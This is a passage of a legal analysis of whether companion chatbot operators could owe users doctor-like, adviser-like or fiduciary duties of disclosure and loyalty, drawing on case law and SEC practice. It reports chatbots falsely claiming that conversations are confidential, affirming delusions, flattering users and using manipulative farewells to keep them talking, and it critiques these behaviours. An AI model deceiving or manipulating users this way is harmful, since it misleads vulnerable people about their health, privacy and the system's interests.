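| Archives and libraries | To keep accurate records | National laws would have to be extended to chatbots |
| EU AI Act | To tell users that they are dealing with a chatbot | A correct label says nothing about whether the answers are true |

The liability reforms then under negotiation did not fill the gap either, because they required a specific injury or a violation of a recognized right. (The EU adopted its revised product liability rules later in 2024, and the European Commission abandoned the separate AI liability proposal in 2025.)

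A German case about Google's autocomplete offers a useful precedent. Google had suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" when people typed the name of a food-supplement executive, and in 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that this infringed his rights. Google argued, in effect, that the suggestions only reflected what other people had searched for. The court reasoned that users expect suggestions to have some real connection to the name, and that Google itself produced them. A court could apply the same reasoning to providers of language models. However, Google had to act only after it learned of a problem, and the case concerned a man's reputation, so it doesn't support a duty to get ordinary facts right from the start.

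Wachter and colleagues therefore propose a new duty to minimize careless speech. It would apply both to companies that provide general models and to companies that build products on them, so the operator of a companion chatbot could not pass all responsibility to its model supplier. Both kinds of company would have to align their models with reliable information, draw on a representative range of sources and report publicly on how they do so. The proposal does not specify how accurate a model must be or what a misled user could recover, which makes it more like a standard for regulators than a basis for lawsuits.

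### Who would decide what is true

One objection is that a duty of truth needs an official truth. Wachter and colleagues reply that no government or company should be the sole judge. Their duty would regulate how a provider investigates and justifies its model's output, with public involvement on contentious topics. This answer is reasonable for disputed history but works less well for medicine, where a representative sample of what people say about quitting antidepressants would contain a lot of bad advice. There, the duty would have to favor expert sources over popular ones.

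Many questions also have no settled answer, and Wachter and colleagues concede that people may reasonably disagree about whether a reply is careless. But a provider could often comply by having the model express uncertainty. "It depends on your dose, so ask your prescriber before you change anything" is truthful even if the model can't reliably give the safe schedule. A regulator could also measure error rates instead of arguing over individual replies.

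On cost, "Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" cites European rulings that upheld restrictions on business in the public interest, such as a ban on marketing wine as "easily digestible". It acknowledges that careless speech does not fit easily among the interests those courts have recognized, and it gives no estimate of the cost of compliance. The retraining experiments by Shi and colleagues give some reason for optimism, since a small, well-chosen training set avoided most of the loss of accuracy. In the United States, such a general duty would also have to survive a First Amendment challenge.

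A narrower duty would be easier to defend. Wachter and colleagues think existing professional duties transfer most readily to systems built for one purpose, such as a chatbot that decides how urgently a patient needs care, because such a chatbot does much the same job as a clinician. A companion chatbot that people use for therapy is a less certain case, because it may do part of a therapist's job without its operator having agreed to take that job on.

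## What doctors and therapists must tell their patients

Therapists owe their clients duties of disclosure that American courts first developed for surgeons. The main duty is informed consent, which means that a patient's permission for treatment is valid only if the patient understood the choice. The California Supreme Court noted in *Arato v. Avedon* (1993) that lawyers often credit the phrase to a 1957 California opinion, but the most influential account of the duty came in 1972, from a case about a back operation.

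### The risk nobody mentioned

In December 1958, Jerry Canterbury, a nineteen-year-old clerk-typist at the FBI, developed severe pain between his shoulder blades. A neurosurgeon, William Spence, recommended a laminectomy, an operation that removes part of a vertebra. Canterbury's mother asked by telephone whether it was serious, and Spence replied, "not anymore than any other operation." He did not tell her or her son that about 1% of laminectomies lead to paralysis. The day after the operation, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. He still needed crutches when his lawsuit against Spence came to trial nine years later.

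Spence testified that mentioning the risk would have been bad medicine, because it might scare patients away from surgery they needed. The trial judge ended the case without letting the jury decide it. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ordered a new trial in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972).

Most courts at the time asked what doctors in the area customarily told their patients. The D.C. Circuit doubted that such customs existed. It suspected that a habit of silence could be mistaken for a custom, and that medical witnesses could present their own opinions as the profession's. It also objected that the rule let doctors decide how much patients were allowed to know. Under its own test, a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably give it weight in deciding about the treatment. The doctor has to judge that position from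 what he knows or should know about the patient. He must also explain the alternatives and what is likely to happen without treatment. A doctor may have to disclose even a small chance of paralysis because the harm is so severe, but he need not mention the danger of infection, which most people already know about.

Many states still use the customary standard, and the choice of standard would matter a great deal for companion chatbots. If a court judged an operator by what other operators tell their users, operators could keep the duty minimal by all staying silent.

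The D.C. Circuit allowed two exceptions. In an emergency, a doctor may treat an unconscious patient without explaining anything. A doctor may also withhold information that would itself harm the patient, for example by distressing her so badly that she could not make a rational decision. He can't use this second exception merely because she might refuse a treatment he thinks she needs, and he has to produce evidence that it applies. The exception also depends on a sound medical judgment about a particular patient. A companion app usually has no clinician to make that judgment, so its operator usually couldn't rely on the exception by arguing that a lonely user would be hurt to hear why the company wants her to keep talking.

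Canterbury also had to prove causation. A doctor is liable for not disclosing a risk only if the risk comes about and disclosure would have changed the patient's decision. The court asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided with the full information. It did not want to rely on an injured patient's word that he would have refused treatment, since by then he knows how things turned out.

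### The doctor's own interests

John Moore had hairy-cell leukemia, and in 1976 his doctor at UCLA, David Golde, recommended removing his spleen. According to Moore's complaint, Golde had already arranged to take parts of the spleen for research. Over the next seven years, Moore traveled repeatedly from Seattle to give samples of blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm, because Golde told him his health required it. Golde meanwhile developed a cell line from Moore's blood, and the university patented it. A biotechnology company gave Golde rights to 75,000 shares and agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000. When Moore asked whether his samples had any commercial value, the defendants told him they had none.

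In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court held that a doctor who seeks consent to a procedure must reveal any personal interest, in research or in money, that may affect his medical judgment. The case is best known for rejecting Moore's claim that he still owned the cells taken from his body, but the court let him sue his doctor, Golde, for failing to disclose his interests. The duty applies even if the procedure is good for the patient, because she may want to consider whether something besides her health influenced the advice. The court accepted that disclosure might distract a sick person from her medical needs, but thought the patient should weigh that herself.

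The California Supreme Court also held that the other defendants (the university, a researcher and two companies) had no fiduciary relationship with Moore and no duty of their own to obtain his informed consent, because they were not physicians. They could be liable only through Golde, for instance as his employer. Chatbot operators can take some comfort from this, because when a companion chatbot gives advice, there is usually no human professional in Golde's position whose breach could make the company liable.

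### Statistics a doctor may leave out

Miklos Arato, a 42-year-old electrical contractor, learned in 1980 that he had pancreatic cancer. On a questionnaire at his oncologists' office, he ticked a box saying he wanted to be told the truth about his condition. His doctors testified that they told him most people with the disease die of it and that a recurrence would be incurable. They did not give him survival figures. His family later put the five-year survival rate at 5% to 10%. His chief oncologist believed that such patients "wanted to be told the truth, but did not want a cold shower." Arato had difficult chemotherapy and radiation treatment and died about a year after his surgery. His family argued that if he had known the figures, he would have refused the treatment and put his business in order.

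The jury sided with the doctors, and the California Supreme Court upheld its verdict. The court kept the test of what a reasonable patient would find significant but refused to require doctors to disclose any particular statistic. It reasoned that survival rates are a poor guide to one patient's prospects, and that a jury can judge whether the doctors told him enough in the conversation as a whole. Ticking the box made no difference, because the doctors already owed Arato all material information. They also had no duty to protect his business, since a "physician is not the patient's financial adviser."

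The ruling would help an operator whose chatbot gave a fair general warning without the numbers. It would not excuse false reassurance, because the court also said a doctor's fiduciary obligations forbid misrepresenting the patient's condition.

### Telling patients when care has gone wrong

Informed consent concerns what patients are told before treatment. England also has a duty of candor that applies afterwards and requires the provider to tell the patient what happened and apologize. According to the UK government's *Duty of candour review*, this duty has applied to National Health Service (NHS) trusts since November 2014 and to all other registered health and social care providers since April 2015.

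According to the UK government's *Findings of the call for evidence on the statutory duty of candour*, the duty applies when something unintended or unexpected happens during care that the Care Quality Commission regulates, and a healthcare professional could reasonably conclude that it caused or might cause death or at least moderate harm. Psychological harm counts. The commission enforces the duty, so a patient does not have to bring a lawsuit.

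The Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings of the call for evidence on statutory duty of candour* (2024) reports that, according to respondents, providers have applied the duty inconsistently and trained their staff too little. It also reports that some patients did not know they were entitled to an apology or to see documents, and that patients and families were more critical of the duty than professionals were. The UK government has since consulted on a professional duty of candor for NHS managers and plans a system for barring senior NHS leaders.

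A broader reform, the "Hillsborough Law", would cover public officials generally. It is named after the 1989 stadium disaster in which 97 Liverpool fans died and after which the police covered up their own mistakes. *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies* (Lawless, 2026) reported that the House of Commons passed it unanimously in July 2026. It still needed House of Lords approval, and in late October *The Hillsborough Law is not being scrutinsed enough* (PoliticsHome, 2026) still called it a bill.

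The English health-care duty does not apply to an ordinary companion app, which provides no care that the commission regulates. But a similar duty would suit chatbots rather well. Suppose an operator discovers that an update made its companion tell users they could safely stop taking antidepressants abruptly. If the operator stores its users' conversations, it could find the people who received that advice and warn them. A hospital would struggle to search years of consultations for one bad sentence.

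### Honesty in psychotherapy

Psychotherapists also need informed consent, and their professional codes are more specific than the court decisions. The American Psychological Association's ethics code, as amended in 2017, forbids psychologists to make false statements about their training, credentials or services and limits them to work they are competent to do. Early in therapy, they must explain what it involves, what it costs and when they may have to break confidentiality. If a technique is not yet established, they must say so and describe its risks and the alternatives. Trainees must tell clients that they are in training and name their supervisor. The code also requires psychologists to end therapy once the client no longer needs it or is unlikely to benefit.

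Chatbots have fallen well short of these rules on confidentiality. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a journal of psychiatry and law, cites investigative reports that chatbots on Character.AI's and Meta's platforms told users their conversations were confidential. Under their privacy policies, the companies could use those conversations for model training and marketing and share them with third parties. Each company knew its own policy, so these cases don't raise the difficult question of what a machine believes.

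The editorial also describes tests in which popular language models went along with delusional beliefs, and says that a licensed professional who gave similar advice would probably risk a malpractice suit. Therapists don't always have to contradict their clients, however. Marsha Linehan, the psychologist who developed dialectical behavior therapy, made validation a central part of it. Validation means telling a client that her reaction makes sense given her history and circumstances, but therapists who practice it validate only what is valid. If a client says that her colleagues laugh at her whenever she leaves the room, the therapist can say that feeling excluded hurts and ask what she has noticed, without agreeing that they laugh.

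A chatbot might need to be more explicit than that, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' research tended to read neutral replies as approval. A companion that answers only "that sounds really painful" may leave the user thinking it shares her view of her colleagues. Adding that there could be another explanation would be safer.

### Does a companion chatbot owe the same duties?

Professionals owe these duties because they hold a license, assess each patient individually and have agreed to treat that patient. Companies that make companion apps usually disclaim all three. The psychiatry editorial points out that a company can also avoid the word "therapy" and offer "life advice" or "coaching" instead.

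The missing license is the weakest of these defenses. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), which involved an unlicensed chiropractor whose patient had become paralyzed, New York's highest court held that practicing without a license did not in itself prove negligence, but that the chiropractor still had to meet a qualified practitioner's standard of skill and care. A company that offers treatment should not be held to a lower standard just because it is unqualified.

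It is harder to say whether a chatbot assesses its users individually. Nobody examines the user of a companion app, but if the chatbot asks about her dose and her symptoms and then tells her what to do, it is doing much of what a clinician does in a first conversation. A statement in the terms of service that no assessment takes place would be hard to reconcile with a transcript of that conversation.

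These duties depend on a treatment relationship, which is the main obstacle to applying them to chatbots. Operators have a strong precedent in the California Supreme Court's *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Kenneth Nally, who was 24, died by suicide in 1979 after receiving counseling from pastors at his church. His parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The court refused to impose such a duty on "nontherapist counselors", whether religious or secular. It had previously imposed a duty to prevent suicide only where there was a special relationship, such as between a hospital and its patient. It also feared that liability would discourage people from offering free or religious counseling, and troubled people from seeking it.

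Several of these reasons are weak when applied to a companion chatbot. The California Supreme Court was reluctant to burden "voluntary, noncommercial and noncustodial relationships", but a chatbot operator runs a business. The pastors had encouraged Nally to see doctors, and five physicians and a psychiatrist examined him in his last weeks. A court could decide whether a chatbot gave bad advice about a drug without judging any church's doctrine. Nally's parents argued that the pastors should have acted, whereas a misled user would complain about what the chatbot told her. Her complaint fits better with the same court's later ruling on the parole officer, who had no duty to speak but had to be careful once he did.

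*Canterbury* gives a chatbot user a further argument. The D.C. Circuit based the doctor's duty on the patient's trust and "well-nigh abject" dependence on him for information. Users can form similar bonds with software. In a randomized trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth, participants reported a bond comparable to one with a human therapist, and their symptoms of depression fell more than those of people on a waiting list. But a patient depends on her doctor partly because she has nowhere else to look, whereas the user of a companion app can usually ask a pharmacist or read the leaflet that comes with a medicine. Trust alone is therefore unlikely to persuade a court to treat every companion app as a therapist. The argument is much stronger against a company that invites that trust by presenting its chatbot as a source of treatment.

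### The four questions in a consulting room

A human counselor asked "Are you a licensed therapist?" would have to answer truthfully. Licensing law separately forbids a false "yes", which is the issue in Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI. Trainees must reveal their status even if no one asks. An equivalent rule for chatbots would require the operator to tell users, without being asked, that no licensed person supervises the conversation. Some state chatbot laws require related disclosures.

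A doctor's duty is strongest on the question "Can I stop my medication?" In a 1980 case about a woman who had not had a Pap smear, the California Supreme Court held that doctors must also explain the material risks of refusing a recommended test or treatment, a holding it recalled in *Arato*. So a prescriber would have to warn a woman who asks this about withdrawal symptoms and the chance that her depression would return. A therapist who cannot prescribe should recognize the limit of her competence and refer the woman to her prescriber. If the woman sued her prescriber for saying nothing, the objective test of causation would help her, because a prudent person who knew about withdrawal would probably have reduced the dose gradually. If she sued a chatbot's operator under ordinary negligence law, she would have to show that she herself relied on the chatbot's answer.

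Informed consent law offers little guidance on how to answer a patient who describes a reckless plan and asks, "You agree with me, don't you?" It applies to decisions about treatment, and if the plan is to put her savings into a business, *Arato* suggests that even her doctor need not warn her about the financial risk. A therapist's obligations come instead from the standard of care and professional codes. The therapist could say how frustrating it must be that nobody supports the plan, and then ask what the others are worried about. She would not have to say what she thinks of the plan, but pretending to agree would be dishonest.

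*Moore* bears most directly on the question "Why do you want me to stay?" Doctors don't have to disclose that they charge for appointments, because patients already know, and a subscriber likewise knows that she pays for her companion. But she may not know that the company tunes the chatbot to prolong her visits or uses what she tells it to train its next model. The company's interest in training data resembles that of Golde, who urged Moore to keep coming back while making commercial use of what he took from Moore's body. If the operator owed a doctor's duty, it would have to tell her that it benefits from both longer visits and her conversations before she relied on the chatbot's advice. If it owed a therapist's duty, it would also have to end the sessions once they stopped helping, and it could not manipulate her into staying when she said goodbye, as De Freitas and colleagues found companion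 apps doing.

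## Investment advice, where software already carries a fiduciary duty

American companies that give investment advice through software already owe their clients a fiduciary duty. The duty comes from the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, as the Supreme Court interpreted it in a case about a newsletter publisher that traded on its own tips. Unlike a doctor's duty, it binds the firm directly, even if no human professional speaks to the client.

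### Trading on the newsletter's own tips

In 1960, Capital Gains Research Bureau mailed a monthly stock report to about 5,000 subscribers, who each paid $18 a year. Six times that year, the firm bought shares in a company and soon recommended them to subscribers as a long-term investment. Each time, the price rose within a few days and the firm sold its own shares at a profit. It did not tell subscribers about this practice, which traders call scalping. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, asked a court to order the firm to disclose such trades.

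The Act forbids any practice that "operates as a fraud or deceit" on a client. Two lower courts read this as fraud in the technical sense and refused the order, because the SEC had not shown that the firm meant to harm its clients or that they had lost money. The firm said it had honestly believed in its recommendations.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the lower courts in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc.* (1963). It accepted that someone suing for damages after an arm's-length deal must prove intent and injury. But Congress had recognized investment advisers as fiduciaries, who owe clients "full and fair disclosure of all material facts". The Court added that the old rules of fraud had developed around land and other tangible goods and were poorly suited to advice. A subscriber could read every issue of the stock report without discovering what its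 publisher was buying, whereas Ollerman found the well on his Wisconsin lot when he dug there.

The firm's sincerity made no difference because Congress wanted to eliminate, or at least expose, any conflict of interest that might bias an adviser "consciously or unconsciously". A firm that profits when a price jumps may start to favor stocks that are likely to jump, while still believing it is choosing good long-term investments. The U.S. Supreme Court thought clients should know about the firm's financial motive so they could judge the advice for themselves.

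This reasoning avoids the problem of establishing intent, which makes deceit hard to apply to a language model. Suppose an operator trains a companion chatbot on signals that reward long conversations. The model may learn to prolong them even though no employee asked for that, and nobody can say what the model intends. A fiduciary operator would have to disclose the financial interest that might tilt the chatbot's replies, regardless of intent.

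The SEC, however, sought only disclosure in future reports, not compensation for past subscribers. In 1979, the Supreme Court held that clients cannot sue for damages under the Act's antifraud section, although they can ask a court to cancel an unlawful advisory contract and order a refund of what they paid. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on the SEC.

### Newsletters and personal advice

The Act defines an investment adviser as anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation, including through publications. But it excludes publishers of genuine newspapers, magazines and financial publications "of general and regular circulation". A chatbot operator would want to qualify for this exclusion.

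Christopher Lowe ran a registered advisory company until 1981, when the SEC revoked its registration. Courts had convicted him of misappropriating a client's funds and tampering with evidence, among other offenses. He kept publishing newsletters that recommended particular stocks, and the SEC sued to stop him. The main newsletter had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Lowe in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), holding that his newsletters fell within the exclusion because they offered disinterested commentary to the general public and did not tailor advice to any client's portfolio or needs. The Court said the Act was meant for people who give "personalized advice attuned to a client's concerns", in speech or in writing. The Capital Gains report was also a newsletter, but its publisher had a stake in the stocks it recommended, while there was no evidence that Lowe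 traded in the stocks he recommended.

Lowe had also advertised a telephone hotline for subscribers. The trial court barred him from giving them information by telephone, by individual letter or in person, and he did not challenge the ban on a hotline for personal advice in the Supreme Court. A companion chatbot is much more like the hotline than the newsletter. The woman tells it what she has saved and what worries her, and it composes a reply for her alone. The U.S. Supreme Court left open how the Act treats an adviser who regularly sends several clients the same advice without tailoring it. The chatbot's operator could argue that its service is similar because all users talk to the same model, but that argument is weak if the app remembers what she said last week and the operator advertises this as a feature.

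Justice Byron White, writing for three justices, disagreed with the majority's reading of the Act. He concluded that Lowe was an investment adviser, but that the First Amendment did not allow the SEC to stop him from publishing altogether. White also thought the majority's approach was circular, because a newsletter may lose its exemption if its advice is not disinterested, but the SEC can't order a publisher to reveal its holdings until it knows that the publisher is an adviser. Chatbot regulators would have a similar difficulty if a duty of disclosure applied only to operators with a proven conflict of interest, since the operators would usually hold the proof.

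### Brokers owe less

Brokers carry out trades for customers and often recommend investments. Under Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in June 2019, a broker that recommends an investment to a retail customer must act in the customer's best interest and disclose its conflicts of interest in writing by the time it makes the recommendation. Firms must also eliminate sales contests and quotas that reward employees for selling particular securities within a limited period. But unless the broker has agreed to monitor the account, its duty largely ends with the recommendation.

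An adviser's duty covers the whole relationship. According to the SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), an adviser who charges a continuing fee based on the client's assets has a fairly extensive duty to keep monitoring those assets. An adviser who sells a single financial plan for a one-time fee probably has no such duty.

A general assistant that answers one question about antidepressants is like the seller of the single plan, while a companion app that charges a monthly subscription and talks to the same woman every evening is more like the continuing adviser. The brokers' rule would work poorly for the companion app because it would apply to each recommendation separately and could fail to cover months of small encouragements that together led her to quit her medication.

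### What a robo-adviser must tell its clients

A robo-adviser typically asks a client to fill in an online questionnaire, generates a portfolio from her answers and manages her account with an algorithm. She may never talk to a person. The SEC treats the company that runs the robo-adviser as a fiduciary, like any other adviser. Its duty of care requires it to give advice in the client's best interest, based on a reasonable understanding of her finances, experience and goals. Its duty of loyalty requires it to eliminate its conflicts of interest or disclose them clearly enough for her to give informed consent.

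Disclosure must be specific, so an adviser that already has a conflict can't write only that it "may" have one. A client's consent to a conflict doesn't excuse advice that is bad for her. Several courts have held that the SEC can prove a violation of the clause at issue in *Capital Gains* by showing simple negligence.

Chatbot operators might hope for much more protection from their disclaimers than contract terms give investment advisers. An adviser and a client can agree to limit the service, but the SEC considers it inconsistent with the Act for a contract to say generally that the adviser is not a fiduciary or to waive all conflicts of interest, even if the client is a sophisticated investor.

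SEC staff published more practical suggestions in February 2017, which the law firm Morgan Lewis reprinted in *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017). These are not binding rules, but they give a good idea of what candor about an algorithm could involve. The staff suggested that a robo-adviser consider telling clients:

- what the algorithm does with their accounts, and what its assumptions, limits and risks are;
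- how closely people oversee individual accounts, and when they might override the algorithm;
- whether another company developed or owns the algorithm, and what conflicts of interest that creates;
- how it uses their answers, and whether those answers are the only basis for the advice;
- what they will pay, directly or indirectly.

The staff also suggested showing the most important disclosures before the client signs up, for instance in pop-up boxes. They said firms should consider testing their code before and after releasing it, and telling clients about changes that could materially affect their portfolios. A similar rule would be useful for companion apps, whose operators can change a chatbot's personality overnight. Under such a rule, an operator that fine-tuned its model to sound warmer would have to check whether the new version gave worse answers about medicines.

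Other parts of the advisers' duty correspond closely to the woman's questions. A firm that is both an adviser and a broker must tell clients which role it is acting in. An equivalent rule would require the chatbot's operator to answer "Are you a licensed therapist?" before she asked. A robo-adviser must also collect enough information to judge whether its advice suits the client, and the staff suggested that it flag contradictory answers. Under that standard, a companion chatbot asked "Can I stop my medication?" would have to find out her drug, dose and history before advising her, or decline to advise.

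The staff guidance is also relevant to the question "you agree with me, don't you?" Many robo-advisers let clients choose a portfolio the software did not recommend. The staff suggested that firms explain why another portfolio might suit the client's goals better, perhaps with a pop-up pointing out the mismatch. This comes close to a rule against sycophancy. If the woman planned to move all her savings into one speculative stock, her adviser could not endorse the plan just to please her, because an adviser must reasonably believe that its advice is in the client's best interest.

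### Schwab and the cash in its portfolios

The best example of a company withholding the truth about its software is Charles Schwab, which advertised its robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, as having no advisory or hidden fees. Schwab held part of each portfolio in cash and moved that cash to an affiliated bank, which lent it out. Schwab then kept the difference between the interest on the loans and the interest it paid to clients.

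From March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab's disclosures attributed the amount of cash in its robo-adviser portfolios to a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology". But its own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would reduce clients' returns without reducing their risk, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022). Gurbir Grewal, the SEC's enforcement director, said the amount was really based on "how much money the company wanted to make."

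In a hypothetical example of such an arrangement, a client has $50,000 in her account, including $5,000 in cash. The cash earns 0.5% in a year when her other investments earn 6%, so holding it costs her $275. If the bank lends out her $5,000 at 3%, it keeps $125 after paying her interest. She pays no advisory fee, and nothing in her account looks like a charge.

Three Schwab subsidiaries settled for $187 million, made up of a $135 million civil penalty and about $52 million in profits and interest. They also agreed to hire an independent consultant to review their disclosures and advertising. They neither admitted nor denied the findings, so the settlement is better evidence of what the SEC will pursue than of what a court would decide. Clients also brought a class action alleging that the cash cost investors as much as $500 million, but it initially failed. InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab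 robo-adviser with $187 million fine* reported that a federal judge in California had dismissed it a week earlier.

The algorithm in the Schwab case worked as intended, holding the amount of cash that the company had chosen. The SEC objected to what the company left out of its explanation to clients. A companion chatbot that coaxes users to stay may likewise be working as its operator intended.

### A stricter rule that the SEC withdrew

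The SEC (2023) proposed to go further that July, with a rule for advisers and brokers that use predictive data analytics, artificial intelligence and similar technologies to interact with investors. According to the National Law Review, a firm would have had to determine whether its use of such technology created a conflict that put its own interests ahead of the investor's, and then eliminate or neutralize any such conflict. The proposal covered natural language processing, so it could have applied to a chatbot that nudged a brokerage's customers into trading more often.

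The law firm Dechert, in *SEC Proposes New Regulatory Framework for Use of AI*, saw this as a significant expansion of the existing duty, because the traditional approach centers on disclosure. There was a good argument for the proposal. If disclosure works no better against financial nudges than warning labels did against flattery in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, clients would be safer if the firm removed the nudge. But a duty to neutralize conflicts requires someone to decide when a helpful reminder becomes a self-interested one, and firms would have had to test a lot of ordinary software.

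The SEC dropped the plan on June 12, 2025, along with 13 other pending proposals (Vedder Price, *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules*, 2025). Its page for the rule, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), says that the agency does not intend to issue a final version and would have to publish a new proposal to revisit the subject.

The withdrawal left the older fiduciary duty in place. If a registered robo-adviser replaced its questionnaire with a chatbot, it would still have to give suitable advice and disclose its conflicts. It is less clear whether the duty applies when a companion chatbot recommends a stock. The advice is personal and the user may pay a subscription, but the operator would argue that the user pays for companionship and that it is not in the business of giving advice about securities. An operator that advertised its chatbot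 as a financial planner could hardly make that argument.

### Profit from time spent

A companion app's operator can have an interest much like Schwab's. Schwab waived its advisory fee and earned money from the cash clients left with it. A companion app may be free or have a flat price, and its operator may earn more from advertising, renewed subscriptions or training data when users stay longer. In both cases the company designs the product and knows how it makes money, while users see only a friendly service. If a fiduciary operator had tuned its chatbot's farewells to keep the woman talking, a line in its privacy policy that it "may" use conversations to improve engagement would not be specific enough.

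However, no federal agency registers companion apps as the SEC registers investment advisers, and nobody routinely inspects the apps' engagement targets. The SEC applies the fiduciary duty even to advisers exempt from registration, but registered advisers must also describe their conflicts on a standard form and submit to examinations. Examinations of Schwab contributed to the case against it.

A companion chatbot's service is also harder to define than an investment adviser's. An adviser's duty depends on the service the client agreed to, and the advice can be judged against the client's financial goals. A companion chatbot will discuss almost anything, and a long conversation may be what its user wants. An extra hour of conversation could relieve her loneliness one evening and keep her from needed sleep the next, so it would be difficult to say when the operator had put its own interests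 first. The duty would be easier to apply to an app that offered help with a particular problem, such as insomnia, because users and regulators could ask whether the problem was getting better.

Finally, financial losses are much easier to measure than the harm from a manipulative chatbot. An accountant can estimate how much each Schwab client lost by holding cash, but the extra time a user spends in a chat after a manipulative farewell has no obvious dollar value. This would make compensation difficult, but it need not prevent a disclosure order, since the SEC did not have to show that any Capital Gains subscriber had lost money. However, the SEC relied on a statute that made the publisher a fiduciary, and Congress has passed no such statute for companion apps.

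## North Carolina's duty-of-loyalty bill and the case for fiduciary chatbot companies

Even without a statute, a court could find that a companion app's operator owes a user a fiduciary duty. Judges have long imposed duties of loyalty on people because of how they won and used someone's trust, but they rarely impose them on ordinary sellers. Two bills in the North Carolina Senate would give chatbot users a right to loyalty without requiring them to prove special trust. Neither bill contains a general rule that a chatbot's statements to users must be true.

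### When trust alone creates a duty

Some relationships, such as lawyer and client, are always fiduciary, and others are fiduciary only if the facts support it. The Supreme Court of North Carolina held in *Abbitt v. Gregory* (1931) that a fiduciary relationship can exist wherever there is "confidence reposed on one side, and resulting domination and influence on the other."

California courts also ask whether the stronger party accepted the role. In *Richelle L. v. Roman Catholic Archbishop* (2003), a parishioner sued over a sexual relationship with her priest. She relied on the law of confidential relationships, which are similar to fiduciary ones and can arise from personal ties. The state's Court of Appeal said that such a relationship requires a vulnerable person who gives power to a stronger party and cannot protect herself effectively, and that the stronger party must have sought or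 accepted that power. The vulnerability usually comes from youth, old age, grief, illness or a similar incapacity. The parishioner lost, partly because she had alleged no such weakness apart from her faith.

One-sided trust is not enough to make a company a fiduciary. In *Committee on Children's Television v. General Foods* (1983), a case about advertising sugary cereals to children, the California Supreme Court let the plaintiffs pursue claims of fraud and false advertising but rejected the claim that General Foods was the children's fiduciary. A company takes on that role only if it knowingly undertakes to act for someone else's benefit, or enters a relationship that carries the duty as a matter of law. Friendship isn't necessarily enough either. In *Meyer v. Cathey* (2005), the Supreme Court of Texas found no fiduciary relationship between two business associates who were friends and often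 ate together.

Disclaimers matter as evidence that the stronger party did not accept the trust, but they are not always decisive. When the toy retailer eToys went public in 1999, its shares sold for $20 each and closed above $76 on the first day. Its creditors later alleged that its underwriter, Goldman Sachs, had advised a low price while secretly taking a share of the profits its customers made by reselling the stock. Underwriting contracts normally put the two sides at arm's length, but in *EBC I, Inc. v. Goldman, Sachs & Co.* (2005), New York's highest court let the fiduciary claim go ahead because the bank had allegedly also acted as a trusted adviser.

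Banks responded by stating in such contracts that they were not fiduciaries, and courts have tended to enforce those clauses between companies that have lawyers. Such a clause deserves less weight when a lonely consumer clicked past it, particularly if the operator then spent months encouraging that consumer's trust.

### Would the woman qualify?

The woman has placed trust in her companion, and her depression and loneliness are the kind of vulnerability courts recognize. If she would stop her medication because it told her to, it also has influence over her. Acceptance is harder to establish, because the operator's terms probably describe the app as entertainment, though its advertising may describe someone who listens, remembers and cares.

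William Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (2026) that courts can already handle such a case by looking at how the company designed and markets the system, how the chatbot presents itself in conversation, and how users actually rely on it. He would place any duty on the company that deployed the chatbot and limit it to what the system in effect undertook to do. "A doctor bot is not a doctor", he writes, and users may reasonably expect less of one. But he would not let companies disclaim the duty in standard terms of service.

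Suppose the woman used one of three products. The operator of an app sold as an "AI therapist" would have the most trouble denying that it accepted her trust. The operator of a general assistant that she came to treat as an oracle, without any encouragement, would be at the other end of Marks's spectrum and would probably owe her little. The hard case is a companion sold for fun that, after some months, starts telling her to check with it before she listens to her doctor. Marks thinks a chatbot, unlike any earlier technology, can create the fiduciary duty through its own speech.

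This last step goes beyond what courts have accepted, and it would be hard to argue in California. General Foods would have owed a fiduciary duty only if it had *knowingly* undertaken to act for the children, and a chatbot operator may not know what its model wrote to a particular user. The operator's general knowledge might be enough, since it built the persona and can measure how users respond. But the duty would then arise user by user, and the operator could not tell in advance whom it had to serve loyally. It would have to treat everyone as a beneficiary or train the model not to claim that kind of authority. Training the model that way would be good for candor, even if no court ever declared the operator a fiduciary.

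If the duty did apply, Marks would have it bar self-dealing, kickbacks and the exploitation of emotional reliance, so it would apply most strongly to "Why do you want me to stay?" Its duty of care would require competence suited to the system's intended purpose and actual capabilities. An app built for companionship would not need a pharmacist's knowledge to answer "Can I stop my medication?", but it would have to identify the question as beyond its competence and send her to her prescriber.

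A fiduciary claim would also make compensation easier to seek, because courts can make a disloyal fiduciary give up what it gained even if the other person lost no money. A woman who stayed up too late because a chatbot's manipulative farewells kept her talking could ask for the subscription fees she paid while this was happening, without having to put a price on her lost sleep.

### What users have pleaded instead

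No user's lawsuit appears to have tested this theory yet. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), which is typical of recent cases, includes claims for strict product liability, several kinds of negligence, unfair competition and "negligent undertaking", but none for breach of fiduciary duty. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, which represents Lines, filed four more suits in San Francisco on October 14, 2026, after a dozen earlier ones. A single coordinated proceeding in California now includes many of them, so its rulings could settle which theories work for many plaintiffs.

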